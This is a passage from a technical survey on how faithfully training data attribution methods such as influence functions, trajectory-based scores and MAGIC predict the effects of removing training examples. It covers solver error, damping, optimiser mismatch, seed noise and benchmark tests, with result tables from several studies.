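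It makes sense that first-order methods do well early, because a very short stretch of training follows the gradient and is too brief for curvature to have much effect. Wei and colleagues suggest that curvature lets influence functions approximate further training for longer, though perhaps never well. All the similarities were much lower for CIFAR-10 and the film reviews, and Wei and colleagues concede that the methods arguably don't resemble further training there at all. Averaging over random orders improved the match in every case, and most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 orders.

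Anyone using this reference must choose how long to continue training. In the two-point model, the second point has the larger effect after one small step from Θ = 0.3, but the two effects are equal at convergence. Wei and colleagues leave open how much further training is right. An explanation that uses this reference should therefore report how long training continued as well as the scores.

### What large language models change

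Nobody can retrain a large language model once for every document in its training data, and developers don't train it to a stationary point, so current work mostly adopts the PBRF. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) gives the standard derivation, then warns that modern networks are typically neither optimal nor stationary. It therefore switches to the damped Gauss–Newton matrix and interprets the scores through the PBRF. To make the calculation feasible, it uses EK-FAC, which approximates the huge matrix with small ones for each layer. The paper reports that Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC in 2023 on models with up to 52 billion parameters.

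Dixon and colleagues steer a model by changing its internal activity while it runs, so that its text moves towards or away from a concept. They use influence scores to decide which example texts should count most in setting the direction. The PBRF suits this use because nobody intends to retrain the model. Their method steered better than earlier ones that weighted all examples equally. That result supports using the scores to choose examples, but it does not test whether they predict the effect of deleting examples and retraining.

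This approach drops three of the four original assumptions. The PBRF objective has a minimum at the finished parameters by construction, so the original objective doesn't need a unique optimum or a zero gradient, and damping guarantees that the curvature matrix can be inverted. The approach still assumes that the change to the training data is small. That is usually harmless for one document among billions, but Bae and colleagues found that the linearisation error rose sharply as they removed more of the data. Adding up the scores of a website's pages is therefore not a reliable way to estimate the effect of deleting the whole site.

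The approximations for large models add new assumptions. EK-FAC ignores curvature between layers, as if a change in one layer did not affect how the others should change. Dixon and colleagues, like Grosse and colleagues, also score only the weights of the feed-forward (MLP) layers. A document that mainly shaped the attention layers, which move information between words, could therefore get a low score.

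Some current work still presents influence scores as estimates of what happens when a training example is removed. Zhu and Cangelosi do this in their 2025 review, where they derive the formula from a strictly convex objective with a unique optimum. They then replace the Hessian with the damped Gauss–Newton matrix because training usually stops early. The replacement makes the calculation possible, but the resulting score estimates how the finished model would respond to a small push away from one example, which may differ from the effect of retraining without it.

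## How much do numerical error, the optimiser and random seeds change the cited examples?

Nobody can evaluate the influence-function formula exactly for a large network, so two analysts can cite different training examples for the same output of the same model, even if they use the same damping.

The difficult part is computing the vector (G + γI)⁻¹v, where G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, γ is the damping constant and v is the gradient of the output the analyst wants to explain. Given this vector, scoring a training example takes only a dot product with the example's gradient. But G is far too large to store or invert, so software has to approximate the vector.

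### Solving for the inverse step by step

Koh and Liang used an iterative solver called LiSSA. It starts with a guess u and repeatedly computes

new u = u − η[(G + γI)u − v]

where η is the step size. At the right answer the bracket is zero and u stops changing. Each step needs only G times u, which costs about as much as a few passes of one batch through the network.

But u settles more slowly in directions of lower curvature. If the curvature ranges from 90 in the steepest direction to 0.01 in the flattest, and there is no damping, the step size has to stay below 1/90 to avoid overshooting in the steepest direction. With a step size of 0.01, each step removes 90 percent of the error in the steepest direction but only 0.01 percent in the flattest. If v has a component of 1 in the flattest direction, the correct component of u in that direction is 100. Starting from zero, the solver reaches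 about 1 after 100 steps and needs about 46,000 to get within 1 percent of the correct value.

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping the solver after J steps has roughly the same effect as adding 1/(ηJ) to the damping. In the example, this extra damping is 1, a hundred times the curvature in the flattest direction. If we interpret influence functions as the proximal Bregman response, damping controls how freely the model can move. An analyst who stops the solver early is therefore measuring influence on a model that is less free to move than the reported damping implies.

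LiSSA has a reputation for being unreliable, partly because analysts have had to guess its settings. Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, derive the settings from G's largest curvature and the sum of its curvatures over all directions, both of which software can estimate. The largest curvature limits the step size, and the step size and damping determine how many steps the solver needs. With damping of 5, they recommend at least 150 steps for the image network ResNet-18 and at least 2,000 for the language model Mistral 7B, whose largest curvature is about 20 times as high. By their formula, those minimums still leave about 14 percent of the starting error in the flattest directions.

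Batch size also affects whether the solver converges. Koh and Liang's version allowed batches of a single example, but Klochkov and Liu show that if the batches are too small, the solver may never converge, even with a suitable step size and more steps. This is because the curvature in one small batch can differ greatly from the average.

### Better solvers and better damping

EK-FAC, the layer-by-layer approximation that many researchers use for language models, gives an answer at once, but running it longer does not improve that answer. ASTRA, a method from Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, starts from the EK-FAC answer and corrects it with iterative steps like those above. It also uses EK-FAC to rescale each step, so that the answer converges about as fast along flat directions as along steep ones. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps.

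To test the scores, they retrained models on 100 random halves of the training data and computed the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, EK-FAC reached 0.25, while ASTRA reached 0.6 after averaging its scores over several trained models. The averaging may account for part of the gain, but ASTRA beat EK-FAC in almost all settings, and averaging helped ASTRA more than it helped EK-FAC. The gap is unusually large for ResNet-9 because EK-FAC makes extra simplifying assumptions about convolutional layers, which scan an image with small filters.

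Bae and colleagues found that solver error is among the smallest sources of disagreement with retraining, but even a small error can change the ranking of training examples whose effects are all small.

On MNIST and FashionMNIST, Wang and colleagues also tried keeping only the part of u in steep directions, meaning those with curvature above a threshold, which lowered the correlation. The correlation also kept rising as the solver made progress in flat directions, after it had converged in the steep ones. Stopping the solver early therefore loses information that helps predict retraining.

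More damping is sometimes better. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) report a case using conjugate gradient, another iterative solver, where raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the correlation with retraining. Flat directions carry useful information, but they also magnify errors because the inverse divides by their small curvature. More damping probably helps when the solver or the curvature estimate is too crude to use those directions well. The paper's default for conjugate gradient was only 10 steps.

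The best settings also varied between models and datasets. One method's scores from the fifth pass through the data worked best for a small MNIST network but did poorly for a ResNet-9. In some cases, training for longer made the scores worse at predicting the results of retraining, which the paper leaves as an open question.

Checking each damping value against retraining would require the very computation that the approximation is meant to avoid. The paper proposes a way to choose the damping from the finished model alone. For each candidate value, the method uses the test gradients and the curvature to compute a ratio between 0 and 1, which approaches 1 when the damping is large relative to the curvature. The analyst picks the value that brings the average ratio closest to 0.5. This gave good results across logistic regression, small networks, a ResNet-9 and a music model, and often came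 close to the best possible damping. The 0.5 threshold is a rule of thumb, though 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well. Because the method is designed to choose the damping that best predicts the effect of retraining, it may not suit someone who wants to know how the finished model would respond to a small change.

### When every training image scores zero

Yeh and colleagues found a more basic numerical problem when they computed influence functions for 1,000 randomly selected CIFAR-10 test images. For more than 300 of them, the largest absolute score of any training image was exactly zero, so all the training images were tied. For roughly 200 more, it was between 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻²⁸.

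They blame the loss, which is almost flat where a model is very confident. With the usual classification loss, the gradient for a correctly classified image shrinks with the probability the model gives to the wrong labels. If that probability is 10⁻²⁰, every influence score for the image contains a factor of about that size. A training image that the model fits similarly well contributes a second tiny factor. The 32-bit number format common in deep learning cannot hold a positive number much below 10⁻⁴⁵, so multiplying 10⁻²⁰ by 10⁻²⁶ gives exactly zero. This underflow probably explains the zeros. The format also loses digits below about 10⁻³⁸, so rounding may have changed the order of some of the nonzero scores.

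The zero scores are nearly correct as predictions, since deleting one photograph would hardly change a loss already so close to zero. But they can't be used to rank the images, because they are tied. Software that sorts them will still return a "top five", which may just be the first five images in the file.

Explaining a class score instead of the loss removes the tiny factor that comes from the test image. Representer values avoid this factor too, because they use the test image's features instead of the gradient of its loss. Yeh and colleagues found that in a made-up problem with two widely separated groups of points, every influence score was zero, while the representer values picked out points near the boundary between the groups. The weight penalty probably also helps, because it discourages the extreme confidence that makes the loss flat.

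### Following an example through the training run

Trajectory-based attribution avoids the inverse altogether. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, examine methods that estimate the leave-one-out effect for a single run, in which an example is missing only from the step that used it. For plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which steps directly against the gradient of each batch, the estimate for example i at step k of a run with T steps is

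change in test loss ≈ η_k ∇L_test · [(I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{k+1}H_{k+1}) ∇L_i]

where η_t is the learning rate, or step size, at step t and H_t is the Hessian for that step's batch. If the batch loss is an average, the result also has to be divided by the batch size.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Removing example i takes its gradient out of the update at step k, which shifts the parameters by η_k∇L_i. Every later step then changes that shift. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, each step shrinks it by 20 percent, leaving about 11 percent after ten steps. Negative curvature makes the shift grow instead. The dot product of the remaining shift and the test gradient at the end of training gives the change in test loss.

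Deng and colleagues sort the possible errors into three classes:

- **Config-level error:** the formula does not match how the developer trained the model, for instance because it uses the wrong optimiser, batches or learning rates.
- **Algorithm-level error:** the formula matches the training procedure but relies on approximations, such as treating the response to a deletion as a straight line.
- **System-level error:** rounding and small variations in how graphics processors carry out a calculation change the result. Retraining has this error too.

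Developers can get the right batches and learning rates from a log of the training run. The optimiser is harder to account for, because earlier formulas assume SGD, while most developers of large models train with AdamW.

### Why AdamW needs a different formula

Under SGD, removing an example from a batch removes its gradient, times the learning rate, from the update. This doesn't hold for AdamW, because removing the example also changes the running estimate that AdamW divides the gradient by.

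The choice of optimiser can change how much an example affects the first step of training. Suppose the batch gradient for one weight is 5, and would be 4 without a certain example. SGD would take a smaller step without the example. Adam's first step divides the gradient by its own size, so the weight moves by the learning rate in both cases. Removing the example still affects later steps, because Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and its square, which carry the difference forward.

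Deng and colleagues derive AdamW-influence, which tracks how deleting a training example changes the parameters and AdamW's two running averages. It needs about three times as much working memory and computation per step as the SGD version.

They tested both formulas on models trained with AdamW. For each model, they randomly selected 50 or 200 training examples. They removed one example at a time from the step that used it and repeated the rest of the run each time. The table gives the rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects.

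| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW formula | SGD formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | 0.01 | 0.043 | 0.023 |
| | 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| | 0.0001 | 0.294 | 0.242 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| | 0.000001 | 0.948 | 0.833 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.01 | 0.048 | 0.027 |
| | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| | 0.0001 | 0.511 | 0.122 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.791 | 0.526 |
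| | 0.000001 | 0.767 | 0.523 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| | 0.00005 | 0.825 | 0.432 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| | 0.000002 | 0.342 | 0.197 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

The AdamW formula does better in every row, but matching the formula to the optimiser isn't enough to make it accurate. At a learning rate of 0.001, a common choice for small networks, the correlation for the convolutional network rises sixfold but only to 0.09, so a list of cited examples would be close to random.

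Deng and colleagues also ran the reverse test on networks trained with SGD. For the convolutional network at a learning rate of 0.001, the SGD formula reached 0.808 and the AdamW formula only 0.036. So the benefit comes from matching the formula to the optimiser, not from the AdamW formula being better in general.

### Why large steps and long runs are harder

Both formulas approximate a curved response with a straight line at every step. A larger learning rate moves the parameters further per step, so the approximation error is larger. Each later step adds its own error to those carried over from earlier steps, so the total error also grows with the number of steps after the deletion.

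The GPT-2 results show both effects. In another test with longer passages of text, Deng and colleagues doubled the number of passages, which by their settings lengthens the training run from 48 steps to 96. The correlation fell from 0.672 to 0.327 at the highest learning rate, but only from 0.810 to 0.785 at the lowest.

Near the end of a training run, by contrast, AdamW-influence ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested on the small networks. Scores are therefore more reliable for examples the model saw late than for those it saw early, and a single ranking mixes both kinds of score.

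These runs are very short. The Llama run had about 64 steps, and its learning rate was set to rise over the first 100, so the rate apparently never reached the values in the table. Training a large model from scratch takes far more steps, and the results give little reason to expect accurate scores over a whole run of that length.

Deng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the straight-line approximation. But AdamW-influence also replaces each Hessian with a simpler matrix built from gradients, and for the larger models it tracks only a random subset of the parameters. Their breakdown of the error does not separate the effects of these shortcuts from that of the straight-line approximation. Ilyas and Engstrom also use first-order scores, which rely on a straight-line approximation, but their predictions are far more accurate. Their test was different, but it suggests that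 the shortcuts may contribute to the error.

An analyst can estimate which scores have large errors without retraining. For a given weight at a given step, Deng and colleagues show that the error is roughly proportional to

η(|d|²/√q + c²/q)

where d is the shift in all the parameters that the formula predicts, q is AdamW's running average of the squared gradient for that weight, and c is the change that d causes in the weight's gradient. Adding these terms over the remaining steps gives an error estimate for each training example. On the two small networks, at two learning rates each, its rank correlation with the actual error was between 0.83 and 0.89 across 4,992 training images.

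The estimate is of the error in the parameters, which does not necessarily cause an equal error in the output. It ranks examples but does not give error bars. It also grows with the square of the predicted shift, so the examples with the largest predicted effects, which an explanation is likely to cite, will tend to have the largest errors.

### One deletion against the noise of training

Everything so far concerns a single training run. A random seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the model's starting parameter values and the order of the training data. Changing the seed can alter an output more than deleting a training example does.

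Suppose the loss on a photograph varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and deleting one training image raises the average loss by 0.001. To measure that effect with a standard error half its size, we would need about 20,000 runs with the image and 20,000 without it.

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured how often this problem arises. They used 150 training images of three handwritten digits and, separately, 500 images from CIFAR-10, which let them study every pair of training and test images. For each deletion, they trained ten networks with the image and ten without it, and took the last five checkpoints of each run. For each pair, they computed a p-value, the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the deletion had no effect on average. Researchers usually call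 a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The table gives the average p-values.

| Data and what varies between runs | Retraining | Influence functions | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, starting values | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.003 |
| Digits, batch order | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10, starting values | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10, batch order | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.236 |

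With new starting values, the effect of deleting an image is usually too small to distinguish from the noise. Batch order matters less. These figures may understate the noise, because the test's formula treats all 2,500 pairings of 50 checkpoints with 50 others as independent.

The last column shows why stable scores are not enough to make an explanation faithful. Gradient cosine compares only the directions of the training and test gradients. Its scores for the digits hardly depend on the starting values, but the actual effects of deleting training examples do, so Nguyen and colleagues call the method overconfident.

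Larger models were noisier. When only the batch order changed, the average p-value for retraining on the digits rose from 0.025 for a two-layer network to 0.370 for a three-layer one. For a vision transformer, a much larger type of image model, it was 0.786, even though the researchers trained only about as many of its parameters as the three-layer network has. Some pairs of training and test images had a consistent effect in most of the experiments, but they were rare.

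None of the methods' average scores correlated with the average effects of retraining. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the methods describe a small local change to the model, while retraining changes it globally. That fits what Bae and colleagues found, but noise in the retraining results would also lower the correlation even for a perfect method.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, take this second view and argue that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". They treat training as drawing a model from a distribution, and try to predict how deleting an example changes that distribution rather than the outcome of a particular run. They report that common methods can closely approximate the distribution after a single deletion. This is a lenient test because one deletion hardly changes the distribution, so predicting no change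 would also come close.

Ranking training examples by their average effect on a prediction would miss those that mainly change how much the prediction varies between training runs. In a small curve-fitting problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the point whose removal most changed the average prediction was not the one whose removal made predictions vary far more from run to run. Removing that second point changed the average only modestly. On MNIST, they used influence functions to find images whose removal should make an output less variable with little change to its average, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

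Influence functions also have a justification that does not need a unique optimum. If the learning rate decays suitably and a run settles at a local minimum, the trajectory formula converges to the influence function at that minimum, except for a component in completely flat directions. On a small regression task, the correlation between the trajectory formula and the influence function rose to about 0.9 late in training. Each trained model then has its own influence scores, and shifting many models by their own scores approximates what retraining would produce. The result does not cover models whose training stops long before it settles.

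### What to report beside a ranking

An explainer can reveal many of these problems by reporting a few numbers with the cited examples. One such number is the length of the residual gradient at the parameters the scores describe, because representer values and the usual derivation of influence functions assume it is zero.

The explainer should state the solver's damping, step size, batch size and number of steps. A simple test of whether the solver has run for long enough is to double the number of steps and check whether the same examples still rank highest. Repeating the calculation with damping ten times higher and ten times lower shows how much the list depends on the damping. The explainer should also give the scores, since readers can't tell from a ranking alone if every score is zero. With a trajectory-based method, readers need to know which optimiser the formula follows, what the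 learning rate was, and when each cited example appeared in training.

Stability across seeds takes more compute to measure, because it requires several training runs. With ten runs, the explainer can report how often each cited example ranked in the top five and whether its score kept the same sign. Nguyen and colleagues advise trusting attribution only for pairs of training and test examples whose effect is large compared with the noise, and say that it can't be used where there are no such pairs. When retraining takes too much compute, as it does for most large language models, the explainer should say that the stability is unknown.

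Averaging the scores over seeds gives a steadier list, but whether it is the right list depends on the reader's purpose. Someone who wants to know why one network mistook an antelope for a deer needs that network's scores. A developer who plans to relabel the four suspicious pictures and retrain with a new seed needs to know whether the same pictures come up in other runs.

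## How is faithfulness tested, and how well do current methods do?

Most explanations are hard to check because, as Dembinsky and colleagues point out, nobody knows a model's internal reasoning well enough to mark them right or wrong. Explanations by training examples are easier to check, because anyone with the data and enough computing power can change the training set, retrain the model and compare the result with what the scores predicted. Retraining takes a lot of computation, so researchers also use less demanding tests, some of which measure plausibility instead of faithfulness.

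### Deleting one example and retraining

Leave-one-out retraining tests the counterfactual claim directly. A good method's scores should rank training examples in the same order as their measured leave-one-out effects.

In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran this test with the randomness held fixed. They trained three pretrained language models for 16 more steps each on 512 short Wikipedia passages. For each of 50 randomly chosen training passages, they then replayed the run without it and measured the change in loss on 64 other passages. The table gives the average rank correlation between scores and measured changes, followed in brackets by the seconds needed to score all 64 passages. A dash means the method did not fit within 183 GB of memory on one graphics processor and a terabyte of disk space.

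| Method | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.845 (1,137) | – | – |
| MAGIC | 0.833 (1,265) | – | – |
| SOURCE | 0.773 (846) | 0.275 (28,026) | – |
| AdamW-influence, sampled gradients | 0.762 (28) | 0.639 (103) | 0.633 (170) |
| EK-FAC influence functions | 0.664 (17) | 0.434 (447) | 0.402 (3,444) |
| TrackStar | 0.523 (34) | 0.332 (289) | 0.374 (368) |

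AdamW-influence, MAGIC and SOURCE follow an example's effect through the training run, while EK-FAC and TrackStar use only the finished model. If scores and effects both follow a bell curve, a method with a correlation of 0.845 puts about 83 percent of pairs of examples in the right order, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A correlation of 0.633 corresponds to about 72 percent, and 0.402 to about 64 percent.

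These conditions are probably favorable. The runs were very short and used a low learning rate, the conditions in which AdamW-influence works best. Some of the same researchers also developed both the method and dattri-LLM. Still, the test shows that a method can keep useful accuracy on a 7-billion-parameter model while using only a small sample of each gradient's entries.

In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) averaged over seeds instead, so their test is about the training procedure rather than one run. LoRIF is an influence-function method that stores a heavily compressed gradient for every training example, so it can answer many queries without recomputing the gradients. They trained GPT-2 on 1,024 passages with 50 seeds and, for each seed, retrained it without each of 50 random passages in turn, for a total of 2,550 training runs. LoRIF's scores had an average rank correlation of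 0.397 with the measured effects of removing passages, compared with 0.365 for LoGRA, an older method that compresses gradients less efficiently.

Both studies deleted passages at random. This keeps the choice of passages from favouring any method, but it also means the studies tested few of the examples an explanation would cite. With 50 deletions from 512 passages, a top-five list includes, on average, only about half a passage whose effect they measured. Most of the correlation comes from passages in the middle of the ranking, so a method could do well on those and still put the wrong ones at the top.

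Leave-one-out retraining also counts against any method that gives credit to both copies of a duplicated photograph.

### Predicting the outputs of models trained on random subsets

The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, tests whether a method can predict larger changes to the data. It works as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, often half of it each time.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on a test input.
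3. Predict each of those outputs by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, and average it over test inputs.

Suppose a method gives four training photographs scores of 3, 2, 1 and −1 for their effect on the "antelope" score of a new image. There are six ways to choose two of the four. The actual outputs in this table are made up.

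| Photographs in the subset | Predicted (sum of scores) | Actual output after training |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 | 2.1 |
| A and C | 4 | 2.4 |
| B and C | 3 | 1.2 |
| A and D | 2 | 1.5 |
| B and D | 1 | 1.3 |
| C and D | 0 | 0.2 |

The two orders mostly agree, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The predicted numbers are far too large, but this doesn't affect the correlation, which depends only on order.

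If we add 5 to every photograph's score, every sum rises by 10 and the LDS stays at 0.77. But photograph D's score goes from −1 to 4, so it now looks helpful instead of harmful. When all subsets are the same size, the LDS tests only how the examples compare with one another, not whether a method has the right ones counting for and against an output.

The LDS also differs from the leave-one-out test in how duplicates should be scored. If a photograph appears twice in the training data, removing one copy has no effect, so each copy's leave-one-out score should be zero. In a random half of the data, a copy makes a difference only if the other copy is missing, which happens about half the time. To do best on the LDS, a method should therefore give each copy about half the photograph's full effect. Because of this specification mismatch, a method can do well on one test and badly on the other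 without making any error.

Li, Le and colleagues computed the LDS for GPT-2 trained on about 233,000 passages. They drew 100 random halves of the passages, trained five models on each half, and averaged the five models' results to reduce noise. For larger models, 500 training runs are impractical, so they used the tail-patch score. To compute it, they trained the finished model for one more step on the top-ranked examples and measured how much the probability of the answer rose.

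| Method | LDS, GPT-2 | Tail-patch score, OLMo-3-7B (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| RepSim (similarity of last-layer features) | 0.010 | 0.144 |
| GradDot (product of compressed gradients) | 0.058 | 0.411 |
| LoGRA | 0.312 | 0.546 |
| LoRIF | 0.343 | 0.986 |
| EK-FAC influence functions | 0.394 | – |

Feature similarity barely predicts what retraining will do. Adding curvature to the gradients helps a great deal, as the comparison between GradDot and LoGRA shows. EK-FAC is the most accurate method in the table, but it took 20 hours for a batch of 487 queries because it recomputes all the training gradients, while LoRIF took under five minutes once its index was built. Li, Le and colleagues also ran LoRIF on Apertus-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, using 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. Its tail-patch score was 0.391 percent, compared with 0.177 percent for LoGRA. Building the index took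 about 200 hours.

The tail-patch score measures the effect of an extra training step on the cited examples, so it doesn't directly measure the effect of deleting them. It also favors gradient-based methods, because the extra step follows the gradients of those examples. On GPT-2, methods with a higher LDS mostly had a higher tail-patch score too, with RepSim as the main exception. The tail-patch score is therefore a reasonable substitute for LDS when comparing gradient-based methods with each other, but it is less fair when comparing them with other methods.

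Even the best LDS in the table is modest. Part of the shortfall is noise that no method could predict, since averaging five runs per subset doesn't remove all of it. Another part comes from halving the data, which is a very large change for methods that assume small changes.

### A near-exact method and its price

Ilyas and Engstrom avoided both problems by fixing the seed and deleting only 1 percent of the data at a time. Their method, MAGIC, reached a correlation (LDS) of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 under those conditions, so this score can't be compared directly with LoRIF's 0.343. In a fairer comparison, using the same test for each method on Gemma-2B, a language model trained on instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97 while the alternatives did no better than guessing.

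MAGIC also passes a stricter test than rank correlation, which is whether the predicted losses match the actual values. Its predictions were close, whereas Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the other methods' predictions to plot them on the same graph. Adding a constant to every score would make the predicted losses wrong, so this test, unlike rank correlation, can detect errors about which examples help and which harm.

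MAGIC computes its scores for one output as a derivative, by going backwards through the whole training run. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, one such derivative takes about as much compute as training itself, and every output needs its own. Explaining a hundred answers from a language model would therefore take about as much compute as training it a hundred times. The 64 passages in the GPT-2 test took only 21 minutes because that training run had 16 steps.

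MAGIC scored 0.833 on that test, much lower than its results elsewhere. Deleting one passage out of 512 changes the loss very little, and such small changes are harder to rank than the effects of deleting several examples at once. Treating deletion as a small change may also add some error. MAGIC did not fit on one processor for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but this looks like a limit of that software and hardware, since Ilyas and Engstrom had already used the method on the larger Gemma-2B.

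Training also has to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight must not make the derivative change abruptly. Ilyas and Engstrom say that many standard training routines are not smooth, though a developer can often build a smooth version. The developer has to do this before training, because switching to a smooth routine for an existing model means training a different model and explaining that one instead.

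### Deleting the examples at the top of the list

A more natural test for an explanation is to delete the examples it cites. Li, Le and colleagues did this for ten test passages, using GPT-2 and the full set of about 233,000 training passages. For each test passage, they deleted either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked training passages and retrained the model with three seeds. The table shows how deletions based on LoRIF's rankings changed perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts a text better.

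| Passages deleted | Highest-ranked | Lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | −0.07 |
| 1 percent | +2.87 | −0.68 |
| 10 percent | +7.87 | −2.65 |
| 25 percent | +13.11 | −4.25 |

The changes all go in the predicted direction, but they don't isolate the effect of the deleted content. The researchers kept the number of passes through the data fixed, so deleting a quarter of the passages also removed a quarter of the training steps, and a model trained for fewer steps may be worse whatever the missing passages said. The results from deleting the lowest-ranked passages are more convincing because perplexity fell even though the model had less training.

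The top row is the cleanest evidence in the table. Deleting the top 128 passages removed less than 0.1 percent of the data, so the loss of training steps hardly matters, and it still did clear damage. However, deleting LoGRA's top 128 did about the same damage. The two methods' results differed only at larger deletions, and even those differences were small for a sample of ten test passages.

This test can't show whether each individual item mattered. If deleting 128 passages hurts the model, deleting 20 of them may have caused all the harm, and the other 108 may have been irrelevant. The test also doesn't check the order within the group, which is a problem because a typical display shows only the top five. It also suits methods that cite many examples of the same kind, since deleting them together overcomes the problem of duplicates.

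### Randomising the model and checking the labels

Some tests need no retraining. Hanawa and colleagues proposed three of them as minimal requirements, so failing one counts against a method, but passing it is only weak evidence that the method is faithful.

The model randomisation test uses an explanation method to rank the training examples twice for the same input, once with the trained network and once with a network whose weights are random. A faithful method should give quite different rankings, because nearly identical ones would mean that the explanation hardly depends on what the network learned.

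The identical class test checks whether the top-ranked training example has the label the model predicted. An explanation such as "this is a cat because a similar image was a dog" fails. For the identical subclass test, Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged the original classes into two large ones, trained a model on those, and checked whether the top-ranked example came from the same original class as the test image. If cats and frogs were merged into one class, a frog would fail as an explanation for classifying a cat. The last two columns show average pass rates.

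| Method | Randomisation | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of raw inputs | Failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Cosine of features from all layers | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Cosine of final-layer features | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Influence functions | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Dot product of gradients | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Cosine of gradients | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

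Comparing raw inputs fails the randomisation test because the network plays no part in the comparison. Comparing features from all layers also fails, probably because a random network still gives similar features to similar inputs.

The test is comparatively easy to pass. Like the δ-faithfulness criterion, it doesn't distinguish a correct explanation from one with every sign reversed, because reversing both rankings leaves their correlation unchanged.

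Hanawa and colleagues present the class tests as tests of plausibility, and reasonably argue that people may stop trusting a good model if its explanations look illogical. Influence functions do badly on these tests, but they aren't necessarily wrong about the model. For example, the four mislabelled antelopes would fail the same-class test for a photograph that the network called a deer, because their labels include zebra and elephant. An explanation that cited them would fail because of those wrong labels, which are also what made it useful.

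The near-perfect result for gradient cosine also needs caution, because the method favours examples with the same label by design. An example's gradient depends on its label, since training on the example pushes the labelled class's score up and the other scores down. Two examples with the same label therefore tend to have similar gradients, which partly guarantees a good result on the same-class test. Hanawa and colleagues recommend gradient cosine in practice, but the class tests could not have revealed the overconfidence that Nguyen and colleagues found in it.

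### Are influence functions any good for language models?

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that influence functions performed poorly in most settings across several tasks designed to test them, and that they took a lot of time and memory. The paper's most basic objection is that the method measures changes in parameters, which don't necessarily change what the model does.

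That result is compatible with EK-FAC's correlations of 0.4 to 0.66 in the leave-one-out test, because the two results are about different things. The influence formula turns the parameter shift into a change in some output, which for language models is usually the loss on a particular text. Suppose that deleting an example lowers the probability of a refusal from 0.97 to 0.95. The loss has changed, and a good method can predict by how much, but the model will almost always refuse as before. Scores that predict such small changes well could therefore give a poor list of the examples that taught the model to refuse.

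So the negative finding is a reason for caution about using the scores to explain behaviour, though they may still be good estimates of the loss. The leave-one-out test does not remove that concern. The correlations for EK-FAC were also lower on the two larger models, where people most want to use it.

### Resembling an answer and supplying it

For language models, people often judge an attribution by reading the cited documents to see whether they relate to the answer. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, built a test in which this check can give the wrong result. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and events that don't exist, then trained nine open-weight models on the articles. Because the facts are invented, a model that answers a question about them correctly must have learned the answer from these articles.

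Each article has paraphrased versions, which count as valid sources. It also has an "anti-document", which shares its topic, names and much of its wording but omits or alters the facts that answer the questions. An anti-document resembles the answer about as closely as the real article does, but it can't have supplied the correct fact.

The researchers then asked questions that had not been in the training text, both plainly and in four disguised forms. One replaces many content words with unrelated ones and supplies a key, another wraps the question in a role-play, a third surrounds it with irrelevant text, and a fourth asks it indirectly. The same article holds the answer in every form, so a method that traces the source should keep citing that article, while one that matches words will fail to cite it.

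The table shows how often a valid source appeared among the top ten documents, averaged over the nine models. Picking ten documents at random would succeed less than 1 percent of the time. The text search results use whichever of eleven methods worked best for each model and type of question. SteerFuse combines text search with the model's internal activity. ScoringModel is a small network trained to match answers with their sources, using anti-documents as examples of wrong matches.

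| Question | Best text search | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Words swapped | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Irrelevant text added | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |

Text search does fairly well on plain questions but loses much of its accuracy when the wording changes, so a good part of its success came from similar wording. Training against anti-documents helps with every kind of question, but on indirect questions even the best method misses the source more than four times out of five. Some of those misses may not reflect a flaw in the method, because a confusing question can lead the model to a wrong answer that no document supports.

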